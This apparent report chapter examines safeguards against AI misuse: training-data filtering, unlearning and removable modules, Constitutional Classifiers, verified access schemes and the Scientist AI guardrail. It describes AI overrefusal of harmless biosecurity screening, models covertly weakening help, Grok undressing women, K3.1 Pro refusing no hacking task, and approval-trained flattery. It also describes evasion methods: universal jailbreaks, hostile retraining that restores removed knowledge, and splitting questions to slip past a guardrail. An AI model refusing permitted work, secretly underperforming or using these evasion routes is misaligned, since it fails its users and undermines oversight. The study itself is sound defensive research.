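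Moonshot then tested whether the model could build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
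| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

*Results on Moonshot's own test.*

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3. The score rose by 57 points over K3 with the material and by 48 without it, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from something else.

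One possible reason is that Moonshot acted late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still there. But K3 had that knowledge too and solved only a third of the tasks, so most of the gain probably came from getting better at programming in general. Someone who understands a complicated program well enough to repair it can often find ways to break it too.

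A laboratory protocol is a precise set of facts that appears in relatively few documents, so a filter that finds nearly all of them leaves a model little to learn the protocol from. But models learn to reason about code from a large number of documents, and removing every document that helps would leave a model that can't program.

In earlier research, models trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text filtered out were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise, along similar lines, that being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge, so a model can do either without training on text about it. They also suggest that a model may need some examples of harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Nobody has yet mapped which abilities filtering works for.

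Many abilities fall between these extremes and combine facts with skill. Planning an experiment, for example, takes some specialised facts and a lot of general scientific reasoning. As models get better at reasoning, they may work out some missing facts from the ones they have, and no filter can prevent that. Experiments on small models can't show how soon this will matter.

According to Maier, Moonshot aimed only to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. But under this rule, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises every time a competitor releases a stronger closed model.

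The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested the released version of K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the model took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access, did so in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and nobody was defending the networks. But K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task. At least in this case, removing part of an ability did not make the other protections unnecessary.

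### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and pretraining a large model again is extremely expensive. So developers would much prefer to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process researchers call machine unlearning.

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, one containing knowledge the model should lose and one containing knowledge it should keep. The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the first collection, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Other methods try to locate the unwanted knowledge inside the model and disrupt it there. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, trains the model so that harmful text produces internal signals unrelated to those it produced before, while the signals for harmless text stay the same.

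On ordinary tests, unlearning can work as well as filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking, an unlearning method, lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did. It also made models worse at using dangerous information that someone supplied, which filtering can't do. Combining the two protected models better than either did alone, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

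Unlearned knowledge tends to come back. Casper and Mindermann report that the best methods designed to prevent this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. This seems to be because training a finished model rarely changes its underlying abilities. Research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues describes the usual result as a "wrapper", a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities that remain largely intact. A model that scores low after unlearning may therefore still contain the knowledge without showing it, much as fine-tuning can hide a bias that remains in a model's internal signals.

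This is a problem even when nobody is attacking the model, because companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, further training on harmless text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtered models were unaffected because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Perhaps the false texts still taught the models enough about how biology is written to guess well.

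### Knowledge in a removable part

A newer approach lets the model learn dangerous material, but only in a part the developer can remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio.

GRAM adds small groups of extra artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. The developer labels the training text by subject. When the model trains on general text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on a sensitive subject such as virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the training algorithm changes only the weights in the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up there instead of spreading through the network, and deleting the module removes most of it.

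A developer that relies on filtering has to train a separate model for each combination of subjects it wants to offer, whereas GRAM needs only one training run. The experiments used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A vetted vaccine laboratory could use a version with the virology module on, while the public gets one with it off.

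The researchers tested the method on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance didn't suffer. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as knowledge filtered out of the training data, whereas knowledge removed by unlearning was easy to restore.

| | Filtering | Unlearning | Removable modules |
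|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before training | After training | During training |
| Making another version | Train a new model | Adjust the finished model | Switch a module on or off |
| Resistance to retraining | Strongest so far, but limited | Weak | About the same as filtering |
| Main difficulty | Finding the right documents | Knowledge remains underneath | Separating linked subjects |

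The separation is not always clean. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the research paper on GRAM, describes a setting that lets the general part of the network also learn from some of the sensitive text. Turning it up makes the model more competent in the sensitive subject but leaves less of that competence in the module. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them. Kimi's hacking ability may be one of them.

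The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Images that were never in the data

The problem of separating knowledge takes another form in image models. A model trained on photographs of astronauts and of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, although its training photographs never showed that combination. Much of the models' usefulness comes from combining concepts this way.

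It also means that deleting every image of child sexual abuse from the training data isn't enough. A model that has learned about children from ordinary photographs and about sexual content from pictures of adults may be able to combine the two, and a filter that judges each picture separately will miss that risk. Developers should still delete the abuse images, which are illegal records of real crimes. Casper and Mindermann note that researchers have found illegal content in common training datasets.

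Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, addressed this in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which it published with the organisation All Tech Is Human. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI committed to its principles, which cover three stages:

- **Develop.** Companies should check where their training data comes from, remove and report abuse material, and deal with the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same training set. They should also test whether their models can produce abuse material.
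- **Deploy.** They should release a model only after assessing it for child safety, and look for abusive requests and results once people are using it.
- **Maintain.** They should keep their protections up to date, and keep tools made for this kind of abuse off their services.

Only the rules about training data remove the hazard in Kletz's strict sense. A developer can follow them by excluding sexual content from the training data of a general image model, or images of children from the training data of a model meant for adult content.

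Removing sexual content from the training data would also make it harder for a model to undress real women, as Grok did for users of X. But filters can't easily distinguish pornography from a medical illustration, a Renaissance painting or a beach photo. In 2022, Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 so strictly that it removed many harmless pictures of people, and it relaxed the filter in the next version after users complained.

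Unlearning is another option for image models, with the same weakness as in text models. According to Casper and Mindermann, the science of protecting children from such abuse is comparatively mature. They think the main challenges are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards that people can't easily remove.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It can't remove the ability from a model that someone has already downloaded, but it can drive apps out of online shops and discourage large companies from offering the feature. That could prevent a lot of casual abuse of the kind that Grok made easy.

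### Once the weights are public

This matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them and run them without filters. Training such a model to refuse gives little protection, so its safety depends far more on what it knows. A pilot test described in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) examined how readily AI models would assist terrorists. It found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models that people had modified to stop them refusing.

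That is why Casper and Mindermann call careful selection and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Their main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, which Casper helped lead, so the endorsement is not independent. But the GRAM researchers, working separately, also found that filtered models resisted retraining much better than a model that had undergone unlearning.

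Filtering dangerous material out of training data is harder to undo than other safeguards, but those safeguards are weak. Casper and Mindermann say that researchers don't yet know which abilities filtering works for, or how to do it well on huge datasets in many languages. For example, a list of English keywords won't catch a protocol written in Russian. They suggest that developers share filters for material such as weapons protocols, since no company gains a competitive advantage from training on it. They also want developers to test how dangerous someone could make an open-weight model by retraining it, which few developers do at present.

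Filtering one model doesn't help much if an equally capable unfiltered one is available. An attacker who finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro has lost some of its hacking ability can download DeepSeek's model instead, which Moonshot itself reports is slightly better at hacking. Filters therefore protect the public best when every leading open-weight developer uses them, and starts before the first dangerous model is released.

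The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, other developers may have only about that long to decide whether to keep it out of the open-weight models they release.

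## Can a deployed system help honest users without helping attackers?

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot filtered its training data, and anyone can download it. A company that instead runs a model on its own computers sees every request, so it can block some and answer others only for certain people. But honest users and attackers often want the same information.

### Refusing, checking and watching

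Besides training their models to refuse harmful requests, most large companies run classifiers on requests and answers. They also monitor accounts so staff can investigate or suspend someone who keeps triggering the classifiers. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened these limits for professionals whose identity and work they have checked. Determined users still get past such measures.

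Refusal training alone does little to stop people who are trying to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to attack Anthropic's Claude. About 16% worked on a version with no refusal training, 14% on a version trained to refuse, and 0.5% when the researchers added classifiers.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards, a task meant to prevent misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined nearly as many of the toxins (76%) but far fewer of the harmless sequences (7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined.

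### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into classifiers in four steps:

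1. **Write examples.** A language model with no refusal training writes questions on every permitted and forbidden subject, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. **Vary them.** Software paraphrases and translates the examples and rewrites some in the style of known attacks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. **Add ordinary requests.** Contractors supply harmless questions, so that the classifiers learn what normal use looks like.
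4. **Train.** One classifier learns to score requests and another to score answers.

The answer classifier produces a new score after every token, so the system can cut off an answer partway through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The list of permitted subjects is essential because it helps the classifiers learn to distinguish dangerous subjects from ordinary chemistry.

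The prototype was very hard to beat but far too strict. Over two months, 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found one technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, which could be due to chance.

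Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for the public, describes a week-long challenge in which 339 people attacked a demonstration system. The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end, four people had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a subject. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one way, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory.

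### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next version. It scores each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. It also works in two stages to save money. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe sends the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final score for these is

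0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage can afford many false alarms, since an alarm leads only to a closer look.

| | 2025 version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | 4.4% of 10,000 computer-generated attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
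| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

*Results reported by Anthropic. The two versions faced different attack tests.*

The 87% drop in refusals reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* comes from comparing two different measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the older type themselves, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so by their figures the newer system cut refusals by about a third.

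The gain in protection is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older type of system over 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in the successor's 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the successor needs only 3.5% as much as the older classifiers.

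An attack that works may still give the attacker worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

Saving compute or time on checks has drawbacks too. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how companies screen live traffic, notes that the strong classifier in a two-stage system checks only what a weaker first classifier flags. OpenAI sometimes runs its checks separately from the conversation to keep answers fast, so a user could read a harmful answer before the check finishes.

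### A hundred false alarms

Attackers are rare, so most of the people a classifier stops are honest. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches every malicious request but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. In 10 million requests, the numbers are:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

The classifier flags about 100 honest requests for each malicious one, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. Catching more attackers can't improve this, because the classifier already catches them all. Even if it flagged only 0.05% of honest requests, there would still be about 50 false flags for each malicious request.

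How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the user only loses one answer, slightly annoying 100 honest people may be justified to obstruct someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If the company closed the account every time, it would punish 100 honest people for each attacker.

Monitoring accounts as well as single requests helps distinguish honest users from attackers. If false flags are independent, an honest user who sends 100 requests has only a 0.015% chance of three or more. But they usually aren't independent. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may trigger the classifier each time for the same reason, so account monitoring can flag the people with the best reason to ask.

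In 2026, Anthropic's customers complained that its Fable 5 model sent biology questions to an older model, Opus 5, if the company considered them dual-use. Anthropic acknowledged in August that this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the company took advice from experts to rewrite the rules for the classifier that screens these questions, then retrained it, but kept a safety margin that still blocks some low-risk questions.

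Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the next update was to reduce interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, and on cybersecurity by roughly 60% per session for some users. Fewer interventions help honest users, but these figures don't measure whether more attackers get through.

### Advice that both sides can read

If two people send the same request and nothing else is known about them, no classifier can tell them apart. For example, someone might ask how a colleague could try to make them unhappy, saying they want to prepare. The person asking may be a worried target or a bully looking for ideas. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very clever AI cannot always find an answer that helps only the target.

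They model a defender and an attacker as players in a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but the game is too complicated for them to work out their best strategies, so an AI with unlimited computing power advises them. The theorem states that three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Full help:** in every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
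- **Some protection:** in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- **No knowledge of the user:** the defender and the attacker can both read the same advice.

The proof uses the fact that one side's best strategy makes the other side's much easier to calculate. Suppose a burglar can try one of two doors, with $3 million behind the left and $1 million behind the right, and a guard can watch only one. The guard does best by watching the left door 75% of the time. The burglar then expects $750,000 from either door (0.25 × $3 million or 0.75 × $1 million).

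If the burglar tries the left door with probability q, the guard expects to lose 3q million by watching the right door and 1 − q million by watching the left. The burglar does best when these are equal, because the guard then can't gain by favouring either door:

3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4

Nobody needs an AI when there are only two doors. With thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in a good strategy, and the advice to the defender reveals them. An attacker who reads that advice then only has to solve a set of simultaneous equations. So an AI that fully helps the defender in every such game, without knowing who is reading, also fully helps the attacker in every one.

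The theorem assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve those equations. It also matters only if the attacker couldn't have found his best strategy without advice, and that depends on an unproved but widely held conjecture about how hard such problems are.

Mattsson and colleagues found a similar conflict when the players lack information instead of computing power. In their treasure game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

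| Who knows where the treasure is? | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 3/4 |
| Both | 1/2 |

If the AI tells only the defender, she always searches the right place. Half the time the attacker guesses wrong and she gets everything, and half the time the attacker guesses right and they split it equally, so she expects ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the AI tells both, they split it every time and she gets ½. In this game, public advice neither helps nor hurts the defender compared with silence.

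### How much does the theorem rule out?

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for help with a tax return or chemistry homework, involve no opponent. Mattsson and colleagues assume pure conflict because it lets them define help and harm exactly, and they don't suggest that most real situations are like this. Their theorem is most relevant when the same knowledge serves both sides, as with a software flaw that one person wants to fix and another wants to exploit.

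Dropping the assumption of pure conflict doesn't always make it easier to help defenders. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a well-meaning AI can publicly confirm which. It confirms strong defenders, which deters attackers. But attackers then infer that any unconfirmed defender is weak, and attack much harder. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

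Full help is also a demanding standard. The theorem doesn't establish how much help an AI must give up to stop benefiting attackers, and sometimes the AI doesn't have to give up any. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation can win whatever the attacker does. In the other two, an attacker who knows the situation can win.

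If the AI reveals everything, each side wins half the time. If it speaks only when the facts favour the defender, she wins for certain in those two situations and half the time in the others:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

That is as much as she could expect if the AI told her everything in private, and the attacker gains nothing.

Some real advice helps honest users more than attackers. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 for an answer that would help only a sincere person with the difficult colleague, it suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a manager, which are more useful to a target than to a bully. But the AI has to know which facts help honest users and which help attackers. Even in a restricted class of security games, nobody knows a fast way to calculate the best facts to reveal in large cases.

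A company can also withhold full help by deliberately weakening answers, but honest users may object. If it does so secretly, they don't know to look elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said in a technical document that the models would give less effective help with developing advanced AI, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026).

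### Checking who is asking

The remaining option is to find out who the user is. An AI could ask follow-up questions that a real target could easily answer, but Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker could make up the answers. Documents are harder to fake, so companies have begun to check them.

Mythos 5 shows what this makes possible. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now offers three levels of access to Mythos and other models:

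| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of permitted work | Analysing malware | Authorised attacks to test a client's or employer's security | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, since the US government helps review each case |

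Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without the usual accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Everyone is still barred from extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also normally keeps records of what members do so it can look for misuse.

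OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026. GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its early models for verified defenders, differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in being more willing to help with security work, and OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is better at finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI initially offered it to a few approved customers because of fears that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

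OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and their planned work before using the company's mainline models under looser limits. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for frontier research in the life sciences. Anthropic said in August that it would create its own route for trusted biologists.

Verified access reduces the conflict in the theorem because the company no longer has to give everyone the same answer. It can also make false alarms less of a problem. Once the virologist has a separate account with looser limits, the company can be stricter with everyone else while inconveniencing fewer professionals.

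An identity check doesn't reveal anyone's intentions, though, and thieves can steal a verified account. Anthropic therefore requires secure logins at every level and background checks at the upper two. Skilled attackers may still get through. Binance says the hackers who robbed it in October 2026 prepared for months and used sham job interviews. People that patient might also set up a convincing security firm.

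The checks also shut out some honest people. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get the strongest tools while independent programmers, who maintain much of the software those companies depend on, are left exposed. These programmers can apply for the lowest level of Anthropic's programme, which partly addresses the objection, but they need a paid plan. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

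Other defenders may be unable to get access at all. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but a hospital's security team in an excluded country faces the same hackers as one in California. Anthropic, a private company, decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

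Attackers whom Anthropic turns away can switch to open-weight models, which catch up with a new closed model in a few months. Turning attackers away therefore only "buys time," in O'Shei's words, for verified defenders to find and fix the flaws that the closed model can expose.

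## Would Scientist AI reduce bias and misuse?

Classifiers and identity checks limit what people can get from a model that could help an attacker. Scientist AI would change the model itself by training it to judge whether statements are true instead of imitating people or pleasing them. That could stop it from learning some prejudices as facts but would leave several other causes of bias in place. Accurate answers are also useful to criminals, so the design relies on a guardrail to prevent misuse, and nobody has yet shown that the guardrail works.

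*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the idea without equations. The proposed system has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical framework and a safety proof.

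### Recording claims as claims

An ordinary language model learns to continue any text in its training data, whether it comes from a physics textbook or a conspiracy website. Scientist AI's developers would first sort the text. They would treat direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts, and record almost everything else as a claim, with its source and date. For example, the training data would include the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but not the claim itself as a fact.

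The central component, the predictor, estimates the probability that a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is true. Whenever a training record shows someone claiming X, the system has to include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. The person might also have been mistaken, lying or repeating someone else. A component called the Explainer proposes these reasons, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

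The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the evidence in the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims only at this answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is poor or the computer doesn't have enough time to work out what follows from it.

So far, Bengio and colleagues have listed requirements for the sorting but have not published a finished algorithm. They expect the sorting to make occasional errors.

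### No reward for consequences

Rewarding accurate forecasts can have a perverse effect if the forecaster can influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly.

To avoid this, the developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward, penalise or select it for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked. Developers could also add later events to a future version's training data, but only as ordinary evidence.

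Consequence invariance mainly protects against misalignment. Developers train today's chatbots partly on people's approval, which can teach them to flatter, and LawZero worries that the same pressure could teach a more capable system to deceive. A predictor that isn't rewarded for approval is under less pressure to learn to flatter or deceive.

### How the guardrail decides

Before releasing an answer, the software around the predictor asks it two more questions. How likely is a certain harm if the user gets the answer, and how likely is it if the user gets nothing? The designers describe the harm in ordinary language. The software then compares the two probabilities in log-odds, where

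log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the user receives no prediction.

Suppose someone asks about a difficult step in growing a virus, and 1 in 1,000 people who ask this wants to cause an outbreak. Such a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the answer and a 1 in 10 chance with it. The answer therefore raises the probability of an outbreak from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the log-odds rise by

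ln(0.0001 / 0.9999) − ln(0.000001 / 0.999999) ≈ −9.2 + 13.8 = 4.6

With a threshold of 3, the system would withhold the answer.

Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. In this example the probability rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, which a rule based on differences in probability could easily miss. But log-odds are less sensitive when harm is already likely. A rise from 10% to 50% adds only 2.2 to the log-odds, so the same guardrail would allow it. The designers would need a lower threshold for such harms.

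A user could also split a dangerous question into ten parts that each add 0.46. Each part would pass, but together they would still add 4.6. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but they leave the details to future work.

The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe, which may not be true when a doctor needs information to treat a poisoned patient. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis.

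### What the 2026 proof covers

A real predictor will never match the ideal posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues wanted to know how likely it is that its errors would fit together in a way that causes serious harm, as if it were following a hidden plan. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable total, compared with never answering at all. They then sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the ideal answers overall. Their theorem is

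probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are made up, because nobody can calculate either quantity directly.

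The proof takes a few lines once C_bad and R_shell are defined, but it does not establish how large they are. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both are small. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many errors in the same direction, and C_bad to be small because nothing in training that ignores consequences should favour the dangerous predictors.

The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that the ideal posterior would be safe enough if used with the guardrail. The proof measures danger by what the ideal posterior would predict, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor can meet the standard and still miss it.

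One of their examples shows how much depends on the errors being unrelated. A guardrail watches over a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason, and the share of such predictors could be close to 1%. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if training barely penalises the errors that matter.

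They also propose testing the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those that are about equally accurate. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### Prejudice, proxies and missing people

Nobody appears to have tested the design on algorithmic bias, so its likely effects must be inferred from how it is supposed to work and from the fairness theorems.

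It looks most promising against prejudices that people repeat in writing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the system could learn from human text without absorbing people's biases "as if they were established facts". Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a derogatory claim about a group starts at even odds, and an informed writer is twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. If ten writers investigated independently and all made the claim, the odds would rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If all ten would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the probability would stay at 50%.

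A language model trained to imitate these ten texts lacks this protection because it learns that the claim usually follows the group's name. Scientist AI would have to work out which writers were well informed and which were repeating a prejudice. If it overestimates how well informed they were, it will repeat the prejudice as a confident prediction.

Scientist AI could still reproduce bias if it were asked to predict a badly chosen proxy. If a hospital asked it for each patient's costs next year, even an accurate forecast would show lower costs for Black patients, and the hospital would repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The hospital could instead ask how ill each patient is. The predictor could then treat costs and diagnoses as evidence of illness and account for some patients seeing doctors less often. This would improve on a model trained only to predict costs, but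 it depends on the hospital asking about illness in the first place.

The system also cannot recover information that nobody recorded. More computing power brings the predictor closer to what the evidence implies, but it does not add evidence. If the data contain few darker-skinned women, an honest predictor should be less certain about them. One version of the design answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and in a police search "unknown" is much better than a confident false match. But the groups with the least data would get "unknown" most often, and a lender that rejects every "unknown" would put them at a disadvantage again.

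Even perfectly calibrated predictions can lead to unequal error rates between groups whose base rates differ. Suppose a predictor gives everyone in two groups of 600 people either an 80% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and is exactly right on average. A court treats everyone given 80% as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, don't reoffend | 60 | 20 |
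| Score of 20% | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, don't reoffend | 240 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 20/420 ≈ 5% |

A harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, even though the predictor has no prejudice. Making the predictor more honest would not change this. To reduce the gap, the court would have to use different cutoffs, get better evidence or stop basing the decision on the score.

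Designers could include discrimination among the harms the guardrail checks for, but they would first have to choose a measure of fairness. The safety proof would help little, because it excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors, whereas biased systems often repeat a single error, such as treating cost as a measure of illness, for thousands of people.

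### An honest answer for a dishonest user

The proof also does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. Bengio and colleagues do not plan to release the predictor without a guardrail, because doing so "could lead to misuse".

In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user enters the statement that a certain series of steps will yield a few grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this prediction would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the guardrail withholds it. If the chance of harm would otherwise have been 1 in 1,000, releasing the prediction would have raised the log-odds of harm by about 6.1.

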